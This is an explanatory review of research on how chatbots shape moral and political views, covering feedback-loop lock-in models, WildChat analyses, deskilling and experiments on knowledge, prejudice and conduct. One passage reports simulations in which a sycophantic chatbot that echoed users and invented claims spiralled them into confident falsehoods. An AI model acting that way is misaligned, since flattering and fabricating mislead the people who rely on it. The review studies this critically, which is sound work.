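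AI can also bring people with different opinions into contact. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants discussed political topics in small groups and could change groups between rounds. When an AI suggested messages for them to send, the groups became less divided by opinion. How much individuals used the AI was not associated with changes in the diversity of their opinions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that adding a bot brought in more arguments, even when people knew it was an AI. Both studies looked at discussions of public issues, and a wider range of arguments may not lead to a wider range of moral views.

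A chatbot can also present an unfamiliar moral view without helping to preserve it. In *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?*, researchers gave four chatbots a survey about conflicts between values. The chatbots scored higher on seeing merit in both sides than on willingness to preserve the difference between them. If they advise people in the same way, they may tell a user about another tradition's view of what children owe their parents, then explain how to reconcile it with the user's existing view.

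Exposure to new views can make people less alike within each country but more alike across countries. For example, everyone in one country might start at 2 on a numerical scale for some moral question, and everyone in another at 8. If half the people in each country talk with a chatbot at 5 and move halfway toward it, the first country will have people at 2 and 3.5, and the second will have people at 6.5 and 8. A survey of either country alone would show new disagreement, but a comparison of the two would show that the gap between their averages had shrunk from 6 points to 4.5. The standard deviation for the two populations combined would fall from 3 to about 2.4.

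## Could feedback between users and models lock moral views in?

Feedback between users and models could in principle lock moral views in, but there is little evidence that this is happening. Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to revise. It might arise through a loop in which developers train models on what people write and prefer, the models influence people, and developers train the next models on what those people write. In a mathematical model, such a loop can make a group far more confident than its evidence warrants. The main study of real conversations found some signs of narrowing in the subjects people brought up, but it did not measure what they believed about those subjects.

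### Hearing your own opinion back

Suppose many people come to think, without good reason, that adult children owe their parents no care. They say so online and give a thumbs up to chatbot replies that agree. A company trains its next model partly on this material, and the new model becomes slightly more likely to tell users the same. A woman who already leans that way asks the chatbot and takes its answer as a second opinion, though it partly reflects what she and people like her told the previous model. She becomes surer and states her view more firmly, and her statements become part of the training data for the following model.

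Users and models each mistakenly treat the other as an independent source. A second witness to an accident adds no evidence if they only heard about it from the first.

There is good evidence for parts of this loop. Developers train models on people's text and ratings, and the experiments in earlier sections show that chatbots can change people's views. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased model favored whichever racial group it favored, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. The paper also argues that such biases grow with each generation of models. That is harder to establish, because an experiment on one model's influence doesn't track how the resulting decisions affect the next model's training.

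### The trust threshold

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what happens if the feedback loop continues. One AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. At each step, every user makes a new observation, which is right on average but contains random error. The users never talk to each other. They report their estimates, and how confident they are, to the AI. The AI combines the reports and sends the result back to the users, who each combine it with their own observations.

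Two numbers describe trust. The AI gives each user's reported confidence a weight of λ1, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ2. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.2 means counting it at a fifth. The outcome depends on a single product:

- If (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 is at most 1, everyone's estimate converges on the true value.
- If it is greater than 1, the estimates settle on a false value and stay there.

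With 100 users and one AI (N = 101), trust of 0.05 each way gives a product of 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the users find the truth. If trust is 0.2 each way, the product is 4, and they lock in a false estimate. The threshold is a low level of trust, 0.1 each way.

### Where double counting enters

To see why, suppose each of the 100 users makes one observation and no more evidence arrives. We can measure a user's confidence by the number of observations that would justify it, so everyone starts at 1. With trust of 0.2, the AI counts each user's observation at a fifth, for a total of 20. Each user then counts the AI's 20 at a fifth, which is 4, and adds it to their own 1, making 5.

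So far this is mostly useful, because the users have learned from one another. But a small part of what the AI sent back was each user's own observation, which that user has now counted twice. The next time, the AI collects 5 from each user instead of 1, although nobody has seen anything new.

| Round trips | Confidence with trust of 0.05 | Confidence with trust of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
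| 1 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 21 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 85 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 341 |

After four trips at the higher level of trust, each user is as confident as if they had seen 341 observations, although the whole group has made only 100. At the lower level, the repeated counting gradually stops.

In the full model, users keep making observations at a steady rate, but the weight of the old ones roughly quadruples with every trip. After ten trips, the first round of observations has over a million times the weight of a user's newest one, so new evidence that could correct the estimate no longer has any noticeable effect.

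A single user can get into a similar loop without any retraining. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly but assume that the chatbot is impartial. When the chatbot always chose the reply that best supported the user's last statement, and could make things up, half the users became at least 99% confident of a falsehood within 100 rounds. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this rarer, but neither that nor telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic prevented it. The simulations used a factual yes-or-no question.

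### How worrying is the threshold?

Chatbots have far more than 100 users. With a billion users who trust the AI at 0.2, λ1 would only have to exceed five billionths for lock-in to occur in the model. Qiu and colleagues caution against inferring from this that lock-in is almost certain, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. They note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends.

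Whether lock-in occurs therefore depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. If the AI averages its users' reports, each report has a weight of 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ2. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many users there are. Nobody seems to have measured either kind of trust for a real chatbot in a way that would show whether the product exceeds the threshold.

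In the theorem, a "false" estimate is any estimate that isn't exactly right. For 100 users with trust of 0.2, the model's equations imply that the final estimate will typically miss the true value by less than a tenth as much as a single observation does. The final estimate is roughly an average of everyone's first few observations, so their random errors mostly cancel out. A group that locked in an estimate this good would be overconfident but not badly wrong. Lock-in would do much more damage if the early observations all erred in the same direction or if the right answer later changed, but the model excludes both possibilities.

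### A simulation with artificial people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the feedback loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 nano play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority formed its belief from the group's statements, and the simulated people then updated their own beliefs. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and were political or social rather than strictly moral. They included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

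On all four topics, the statements became much more alike, and the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg started in two camps but were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds.

The instructions probably contributed to this result. The simulated people had to state their belief in under ten words, take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, which made it hard to stay in the middle. The authority had to choose from statements already in circulation, and repeatedly choosing this way can reduce variety by chance alone. The simulated people also received no new evidence, so the simulation shows convergence but can't show whether the final views would have been hard to revise.

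### What WildChat users wrote about

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A website gave people free access to the models in return for permission to share what they wrote. The data covered 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year in 2023 and 2024.

The researchers used language models to extract concepts from the messages, such as "climate change", and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both:

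diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If no pair shares a branch smaller than the whole tree, diversity is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, diversity is 1 − log(1,000) / log(1,000,000) = 0.5.

Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. A feedback loop that narrows what people think about should reduce diversity in both, unless a stronger influence outweighed it. People could choose between the models, so each trend may also reflect changes in who used which model and for what.

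The researchers then looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The trend in diversity turned downward at all three updates they had data for, two of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4. With other measures of diversity, the results for the second GPT-3.5 update were mixed.

### The kink design

This method is called a regression kink design, which economists use to study rules such as unemployment benefits that rise with a worker's past wages up to a cap. Workers just below and just above the cap are much alike, so if the relationship between past wages and time unemployed bends sharply at exactly that wage, the benefits are probably the cause. Qiu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to dates. Most other influences on what people write should change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it.

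The reasoning is weaker with dates because other things can change suddenly too. An election campaign, the start of a school term or a popular post about the website could bend the trend in the same week as an update. Messages from neighboring days also tend to be similar, which can make chance bends look significant. Testing many dates without an update would show how often the trend bends anyway. The researchers acknowledge the general problem and call their results early-stage evidence.

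An update also changes many things at once. A new version might write better code, refuse more requests or give shorter answers, and users would adjust what they ask. Even if the updates caused the downturns, that wouldn't show that training on users' opinions was responsible.

To check whether individuals had changed, rather than the mix of users, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users. They estimated the effect of updates on each person's diversity in six ways, and all six estimates were negative. Two were statistically significant, but the main one, which used 181 people, was not (p = 0.07). The agreement among the six is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they came from overlapping sets of people and messages. If one is negative by chance, the others are likely to be negative too.

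### Later evidence on users' habits

No one seems to have directly replicated the WildChat analysis, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the overall trends in WildChat reflect changes in individuals. The study followed about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The average conversation changed considerably over six months, mainly because newcomers used the chatbot differently, while individual users changed much less.

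Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias. A large share of its messages also looked like automated requests rather than conversations, which is why Qiu and colleagues had removed 97,809 conversations with repeated openings.

Hicke and Tomlinson found inconsistent evidence of narrowing. Copilot users pursued 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time. In WildChat, users with low or moderate activity pursued more kinds, while the most active users showed no significant change. The categories are as broad as "entertainment" or "law and politics", so we can't infer anyone's values from them.

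*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined how WildChat users phrased their requests. Most people settled into a few habits within their first handful of conversations. But when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their first requests to GPT-4 differed more from their last requests to GPT-3.5 than those last requests had differed from each other. This is compatible with the fall in diversity at updates, which concerned subject matter rather than phrasing. It also shows that people may write differently just because they are trying out a new model.

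### Subjects and convictions

Even a perfect measure of the concepts people mention would leave out most of what matters for lock-in, because it wouldn't measure their opinions about those concepts. If one user asks for arguments against abortion and another asks for arguments in favor, the measure counts their messages as alike because both contain the concept "abortion", even if the two users hold opposite views. During an election, everyone may write about the same two candidates while their opinions move further apart. A group might also score high on diversity because it discusses abortion, halal food and prison reform, even though its members agree about all three.

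Even if researchers measured convictions directly, a fall in diversity could reflect either lock-in or successful learning, because users in Qiu's model end up agreeing both above and below the threshold. The same ambiguity applies to the narrowing after a single conversation, discussed in the previous section. In lock-in, unlike in successful learning, people stop responding to good evidence or arguments, and the WildChat analysis didn't measure whether that happened.

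### Does the theorem apply to morality?

The theorem assumes that a true value exists and that people make independent observations of it that are right on average. Both assumptions suit estimates of a country's population better than judgments about what children owe their parents.

Some philosophers think moral questions have true answers that don't depend on what anyone believes. If they are right, the first assumption may be acceptable, although a single number is a crude way to represent a moral answer. The second assumption is still doubtful. The nearest thing to a moral observation is probably a judgment about a particular case, and people who grew up in the same society can share the same mistakes. Most colonists in 1688 would have judged slavery acceptable, and averaging their judgments would not have corrected that error. The reassuring half of the theorem, that low trust leads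 to the truth, then fails, and people could miss the truth even with no AI involved.

If moral questions have no true answers, a group can't lock in a false answer. Qiu and colleagues say that in that case a population may instead converge on harmful beliefs, and give slavery and racism as examples. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because it contains no measure of harm. A proof would also need a standard for judging which views are worse.

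Double counting carries over most easily, because it doesn't depend on whether there is a moral truth. The woman who took the chatbot's reply as a second opinion was wrong about where it came from. She became more confident without a new reason, which is entrenchment. If enough people make the same mistake, views that happened to be common when the loop began could last longer than the arguments for them justify.

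### Should models learn from people faster or more slowly?

Two other models of the loop lead to opposite advice about how quickly an AI should update. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes people who each receive one piece of evidence at the start, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their acquaintances and an AI. Each person belongs to either a majority or a minority group and talks mostly with others in that group. If the AI retrains quickly, almost no way of weighting its training data improves learning across the whole range of societies the researchers consider. If it retrains slowly enough, some weightings do.

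If the majority is twice as large as the minority and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI always makes learning worse when the majority supplies more than 80% of the training weight. Separate AIs improve learning on every topic when each specializes in one topic and learns about it from the people who know it best.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study values instead of factual beliefs. Each person has an AI assistant that keeps a picture of their values and pulls them toward it. Meanwhile, the values that best suit their society keep changing at a steady speed v. In the long run, people lag behind by:

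lag = (1 + α/λ) × v / w

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its model of the person, and w is how quickly people learn from experience. The researchers set α and λ to 0.1 by default, which makes the lag twice as long as it would be with no assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 makes the lag only 20% longer. These assistants should therefore learn from people quickly.

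The advice differs because the models make different assumptions about new evidence. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the truth is fixed and all the evidence arrives at the start, so an AI that keeps retraining mostly takes in beliefs it has already influenced. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the target keeps changing and people keep learning about it, so old information about their values goes out of date. Which advice suits moral views depends on whether people are changing their minds for good reasons or repeating what a chatbot told them, and a developer can't easily tell which.

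Tomašev and colleagues' target, the set of values that works best for someone under current conditions, is also not a moral standard. In a slave society, it might include tolerating slavery. If a bad norm were spreading, an assistant that held people to their earlier values could slow it. The researchers acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity.

### What could keep views open to revision?

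A feedback loop locks views in only if it outweighs everything else that changes people's minds. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without imitating people as other influences. In mathematics, for example, developers can reward a model for proofs that a computer has checked, whatever its users believe. Moral questions have no comparable check, so this protection is weakest for purely moral views.

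People also don't accept everything an AI tells them. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) fits a model to an experiment in which people judged whether news was true after seeing an AI's rating. The rating significantly influenced their judgments, but not everyone copied it. Their private impressions could lead them to reject the rating when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated a population of AI users. When they could see others using AI without checking its answers, they stopped checking too, and the whole group came to rely on the AI too much. Letting them see others check the answers reversed this.

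Weak or short-lived influence would also break the loop. Rahman and colleagues found that most of the shift in people's priorities had disappeared by the next task, and a shift that fades within minutes is unlikely to reach the next model's training data. But the shifts in verdicts that Lyu and colleagues measured lasted at least two weeks, so we can't assume that shifts in every kind of moral view fade so quickly.

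People also keep having experiences that don't come from a chatbot. The woman who was sure that children owe their parents nothing may spend a year caring for her father and stop believing it. In Qiu's model, she would already be so confident that the year would make almost no difference to her view. Real people do sometimes change firm convictions after an experience like that, and lock-in would require such changes to be much less common.

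## Does talking with AI make people better informed or better at moral reasoning?

Talking with a chatbot improves people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet does. A chatbot that only asks questions can also help people argue more carefully with those who disagree with them. But people who let an AI do their thinking tend to do worse when they next have to think alone. There is also very little evidence that talking with AI makes anyone behave better. So a person can improve by one standard, such as accuracy, while getting worse or staying the same by another.

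### Two designs for a moral assistant

Philosophers proposed using AI for moral improvement before chatbots became common. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe a program that would start from the user's own principles and apply them more consistently than the user does. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The advisor would share these qualities but wouldn't assume that one set of principles is right for everyone.

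Suppose a manager believes that promotions should go to the most capable person but is about to promote a friend. The advisor would compare the candidates' records, as the manager's principle requires, and might recommend someone else. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such advice would increase people's autonomy, because they would act on their values instead of their biases. They also think it would help people reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person has revised their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together.

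The standard of improvement here is the user's own principles, so the advice can only be as good as those principles. Unless the designers ruled some principles out, a manager who sincerely believed that women shouldn't supervise men would get consistent advice to pass women over.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose an assistant that asks questions and leaves the answer to the user. It might ask the manager what makes the friend more capable, and whether that reason would be convincing if a colleague used it to justify promoting someone else. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI could do more for people's morals than human teaching only if it strengthened their capacity to decide for themselves. A researcher interviewed by Nautilus objects that advisors built around a user's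 values won't strengthen that capacity. Nobody had developed a Socratic assistant commercially at the time of the interview, but researchers can now make one by giving an ordinary chatbot suitable instructions.

### Moral deskilling

The main objection to an AI moral advisor is that people may lose moral skills they no longer practice. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, compares these skills to those of twentieth-century machinists, whose practical knowledge lost its value when factories automated their work. Moral skills might include noticing that a sister's anger is really exhaustion, or refusing a request without humiliating the person who made it. Vallor considers such skills essential for developing practical wisdom and good character. The paper's examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots, but the argument applies at least as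 well to a chatbot that gives moral verdicts.

Vallor accepts one reply, that technology can also build moral skills, but doubts that market and cultural forces currently favor this. Another reply is that a chatbot can only replace practice that would otherwise have happened. If a man would have sent his brother an angry message without a second thought, discussing it with a chatbot first gives him more practice.

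A third reply is that losing a skill doesn't matter if a tool does the job better, as calculators do with long division. This is less convincing for moral skills, because people often need them when they have no time to consult anything. A father whose son starts crying at dinner has to respond at once. He also has to notice that something is wrong before he can think of asking for advice.

Researchers have hardly tested the objection directly. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), most of the literature on moral deskilling consists of conceptual and narrative reviews. There is better evidence on what people learn from chatbots and how well they reason while using one and afterward.

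### Knowledge

For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people just after the July 2024 UK election. They estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their choice. They then had 1,147 people research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after doing the research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics, so the two topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

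People who researched with a chatbot came to believe true statements more and false ones less, to about the same degree as people who used search. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, about two minutes sooner than search users. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the study's researchers work, concludes that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse".

The evidence that people learn equally well from chatbots and search is less precise than the paper's title suggests. The best estimate of the difference was close to zero, but the data are compatible with people learning anywhere from about a third less with chatbots than with search to about 50% more.

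In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and this made no detectable difference to what people believed. But the design could have hidden an effect. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and the sycophantic one supported whatever the user already believed. Either could have moved some people toward the truth and others away from it, and these changes would partly cancel out in the averages.

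After doing research, people also agreed somewhat more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, whether they had used a chatbot or a search engine. They may have learned facts that favored progressive policies, or both sources may have had a similar slant.

Two American studies support the main result. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or nothing to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. They did about as well as Google users on most measures, but had a better understanding of the material they had researched.

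Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot, BallotBot, that used California's official voter guide to answer questions during the November 2024 elections. Compared with voters who used an ordinary digital guide, its users were better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures and were less overconfident, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

The comparison between chatbots and web search in Luettgau's trials is partly out of date, because the chatbots lacked web search, which current ones typically have, and many search engines now display AI summaries. All three studies also tested knowledge of political facts, which can correct a moral view only when the view depends on those facts.

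### Support for transgender rights

Some researchers have used chatbots to try to reduce prejudice, which many people would count as a moral improvement. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) based their experiment in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* on deep canvassing, in which trained volunteers hold long, nonjudgmental conversations with voters. Earlier studies found that such conversations can reduce prejudice against transgender people for months, but holding them takes a lot of skilled labor.

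In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire about how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Over about six exchanges, the chatbot then argued for transgender rights by appealing to each person's main values. For example, it might mention the positions of medical associations to someone who valued authority, or religious teachings about human dignity to someone who valued purity.

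The table shows the difference between the two groups, adjusted for people who dropped out. Only the differences measured right after the conversation were statistically significant.

| Measure | Right after | One week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth toward transgender people (0 to 100) | +3.9 points | +1.7 points |
| Agreement with equal rights and protections (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.09 |
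| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition (standard deviations) | +0.23 | +0.04 |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains shrank considerably within a week. The drop is clearest for willingness to act. The small effect on agreement with rights was about the same size a week later, but it was no longer statistically significant because more than half the participants hadn't returned, which made the estimate much less precise.

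The immediate results also have weaknesses. In the chatbot group, 12% of people dropped out before the first set of questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the chatbot had annoyed most of those who left, the remaining group would look more supportive than the full group really was. Under the worst assumptions about who left, only the effect on willingness to act stays above zero. But the chatbot was instructed to suggest action at the end, so some people may have said they were willing because they had just agreed with the chatbot.

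It's also unclear whether matching arguments to people's values helped. The chatbot mostly argued from fairness, whatever the person valued, and in 16% of conversations it used neither of the person's two main values. A closer match was associated with a larger immediate gain in warmth, but there was no comparison group that received a standard argument. People who put more weight on loyalty, authority or purity changed their attitudes less.

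Whether the shift was an improvement depends on one's view of transgender rights. Supporters can call it progress by the standard of equal treatment, while opponents may be glad that much of it faded. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers chose the direction in advance and told the chatbot to argue for it. The study also measured attitudes and feelings, not how well anyone reasoned about the issue.

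### A chatbot that asks questions

The best test of the Socratic idea measured how well people argued with each other afterward. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss one of three policies by text in groups of three: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. These are political questions, though all three have a moral side.

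Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to stay neutral and help them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to the same questions alone. A control group watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions on seven aspects of quality, including how well people justified their positions, whether they respected counterarguments and whether they looked for agreement. A message that only said "I'm against it" scored low. In one high-scoring message, a participant accepted the benefits of facial recognition but proposed that police search recorded footage with a warrant instead of scanning crowds. Groups that had talked with the chatbot scored higher than the control group (an effect size of 0.31) and higher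 than groups that had written alone (0.27). Writing alone had no detectable benefit. Only groups whose members had started out on opposite sides benefited from the chatbot.

One weak point in the scoring is that the same Google model, Gemma 4, asked the questions and later graded the discussions. If participants picked up its phrasing or its way of organizing an argument, it might have graded them too generously. The researchers did check a sample of 108 messages against human judgments and compared the scores with those of a second model, also from Google.

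Before the discussion, people who had talked with the chatbot also reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than the other two groups did, with effect sizes of about 0.17, but nobody tested whether they could state an opponent's case accurately. After the discussion, most differences between the groups had disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that the other participants caught up by talking with real opponents. If so, talking with the chatbot gave people some benefits early that they would have gained from a good discussion anyway.

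People who used the chatbot also tended to change their minds earlier. About 30% of them changed their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 17% of the control group, but by the end the total amount and direction of change were about the same in each group. This suggests that the chatbot got people to reconsider without steering them to one side. Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did.

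### Opponents, role-play and humility

Chatbots can also make people reason by arguing against them. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own position against an AI's counterarguments softened it and thought better of their opponents. Their views on three other issues didn't change, and some of their hostility toward opponents returned between sessions. The effect looks more like persuasion on one issue than a general improvement in reasoning. How a chatbot argues may also matter. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* describes research in which persuasive chatbots encouraged self-reflection, while combative ones led people to reinforce their own counterarguments.

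Another exercise is to argue for the other side. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people argue for either their own or the opposing view, in a debate or in writing. Arguing the opposing view reduced hostility and changed people's positions. About two weeks later, the changes in position had lasted in both formats, but the reduction in hostility had lasted only among those who had debated. People may have come to understand the other side, or they may have talked themselves into it, and only the first would be an improvement in reasoning.

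Considering a wider range of arguments is another sign of better reasoning. In the second experiment in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, groups with a moderator identified as an AI raised 8% more distinct arguments. When the bot posed as an ordinary participant, it made no significant difference. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports much larger gains from group exercises in which AI agents joined discussions about the ethics of technology. Nearly everyone became more aware of ethical issues, but the tests only compared participants before and after the exercises. Participants attributed much of their improvement to listing the people a design might affect and writing reviews from those people's perspective, which a class could do without AI.

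Good reasoners must also be able to suspect that they are wrong. This may be hard in moral matters, since participants in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment considered themselves more ethical than the other participants. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested whether a chatbot could increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be mistaken. The chatbot explained the idea to participants, then asked them to apply it to examples and invent their own. A control group had an unrelated conversation of similar length.

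On a seven-point questionnaire, humility rose by 0.19 points more in the first group than in the control group, an effect size of 0.46. The difference was the same two weeks later. About 15% of the first group improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group. The lasting effect is impressive because earlier attempts, including a five-week philosophy course, had mostly failed.

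But the chatbot had just taught people what intellectual humility is and why it is valuable before they answered a questionnaire about whether they had it. Some may have learned which answers sound humble. A better test would be to show them good evidence against something they believe and see whether they change their minds. None of these trials measured whether each person's moral judgments became more consistent with each other, which is the main benefit Giubilini and Savulescu hoped for.

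### Thinking alone afterward

The trials above tested chatbots designed to make people think. Several other experiments have measured how people reason after relying on an ordinary chatbot, which answers their questions. None of these experiments used moral problems, so they bear on Vallor's objection only by analogy.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for help until the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone then tried three more problems alone. In the larger experiment, with 585 people, the group given the AI solved 71% of these three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The difference was small but statistically significant. The difference was larger in a smaller experiment, 57% against 74%, but the two groups were less comparable.

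The result varied with how people in the larger experiment said they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved alone afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| Hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| No use | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% |

This pattern fits the idea that getting answers does harm but getting hints does not. However, people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did better than the control group, which can't be because of anything the AI taught them. They were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with. Those who asked for answers may have been less so, although all the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles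 did worse once it was gone.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task closer to moral reasoning. They gave 393 people a set of documents that conflicted and varied in reliability, and asked them to decide a civic question and defend the decision in an essay. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

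People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had only 10 minutes, but people who started on their own did better when they had 30. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of what the documents contained. They may have relied on its account of the evidence instead of working through the documents themselves. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions, so people may not notice when a chatbot makes their reasoning worse.

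If this carries over to moral decisions, someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home should first think it through alone and then ask a chatbot what they missed. People usually have far more than 30 minutes to make such a decision.

These experiments lasted less than an hour, but Vallor is worried about effects over years. The best-known field evidence comes from a study, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. But the study covered only 19 doctors, their patients differed between the two periods, and other measures of their skill didn't clearly decline. Even if the doctors did get worse at spotting growths, that wouldn't show that people lose the ability to notice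 that someone is hurt.

### Conduct

Most of the chatbot studies measured what people said, and people can reason well about what they ought to do and then not do it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with real money. Participants had earned a chance to win £97 in a lottery and decided how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They preferred an AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed how they behaved. People's preference for a chatbot's advice is therefore poor evidence that it improves their conduct. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did affect people's choices, though not necessarily for the better.

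Ethics teaching by humans is a useful comparison, although researchers have rarely measured its effect on behavior either. Eric Schwitzgebel had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors on many measures, including donating to charity and answering students' emails, so he expected a class on the ethics of eating meat to have no detectable effect on what students ate. His co-authors, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, expected an effect.

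In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read a philosopher's argument against eating meat, discussed it in a 50-minute class and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. The others did the same with an argument for giving to charity. Assignment to the classes was only partly random. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students.

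Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat ethics group, a drop of about one meat purchase in eight, and stayed at 52% in the other group. In a questionnaire, 43% of the meat ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the other group. The researchers chose this topic partly because philosophers who write about it largely agree that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat, and by that standard the meat ethics group's conduct improved.

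It wasn't clear what had caused the change, since all the teaching assistants leading the meat discussions were vegetarian and many students had watched at least some of the video. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with teaching assistants who had varied diets, and showed the video in only half the classes. Meat purchases again fell, from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, but stayed constant among students not taking the courses. The video made no difference to students' opinions, though it may have strengthened the effect on what they bought. This time the receipts came from only 113 of the students taking the courses, too few to confidently separate the effects of the argument, the video and the discussion.

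The effect of a single class may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar study by Jalil and others, in which economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

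## How can moral improvement be told from mere change?

Philosophers have proposed several standards that can tell moral improvement from mere change in some cases, but no standard can do so in every case. They are better at ruling out improvement, for instance when a new view rests on a false claim, than at confirming it on questions people still dispute.

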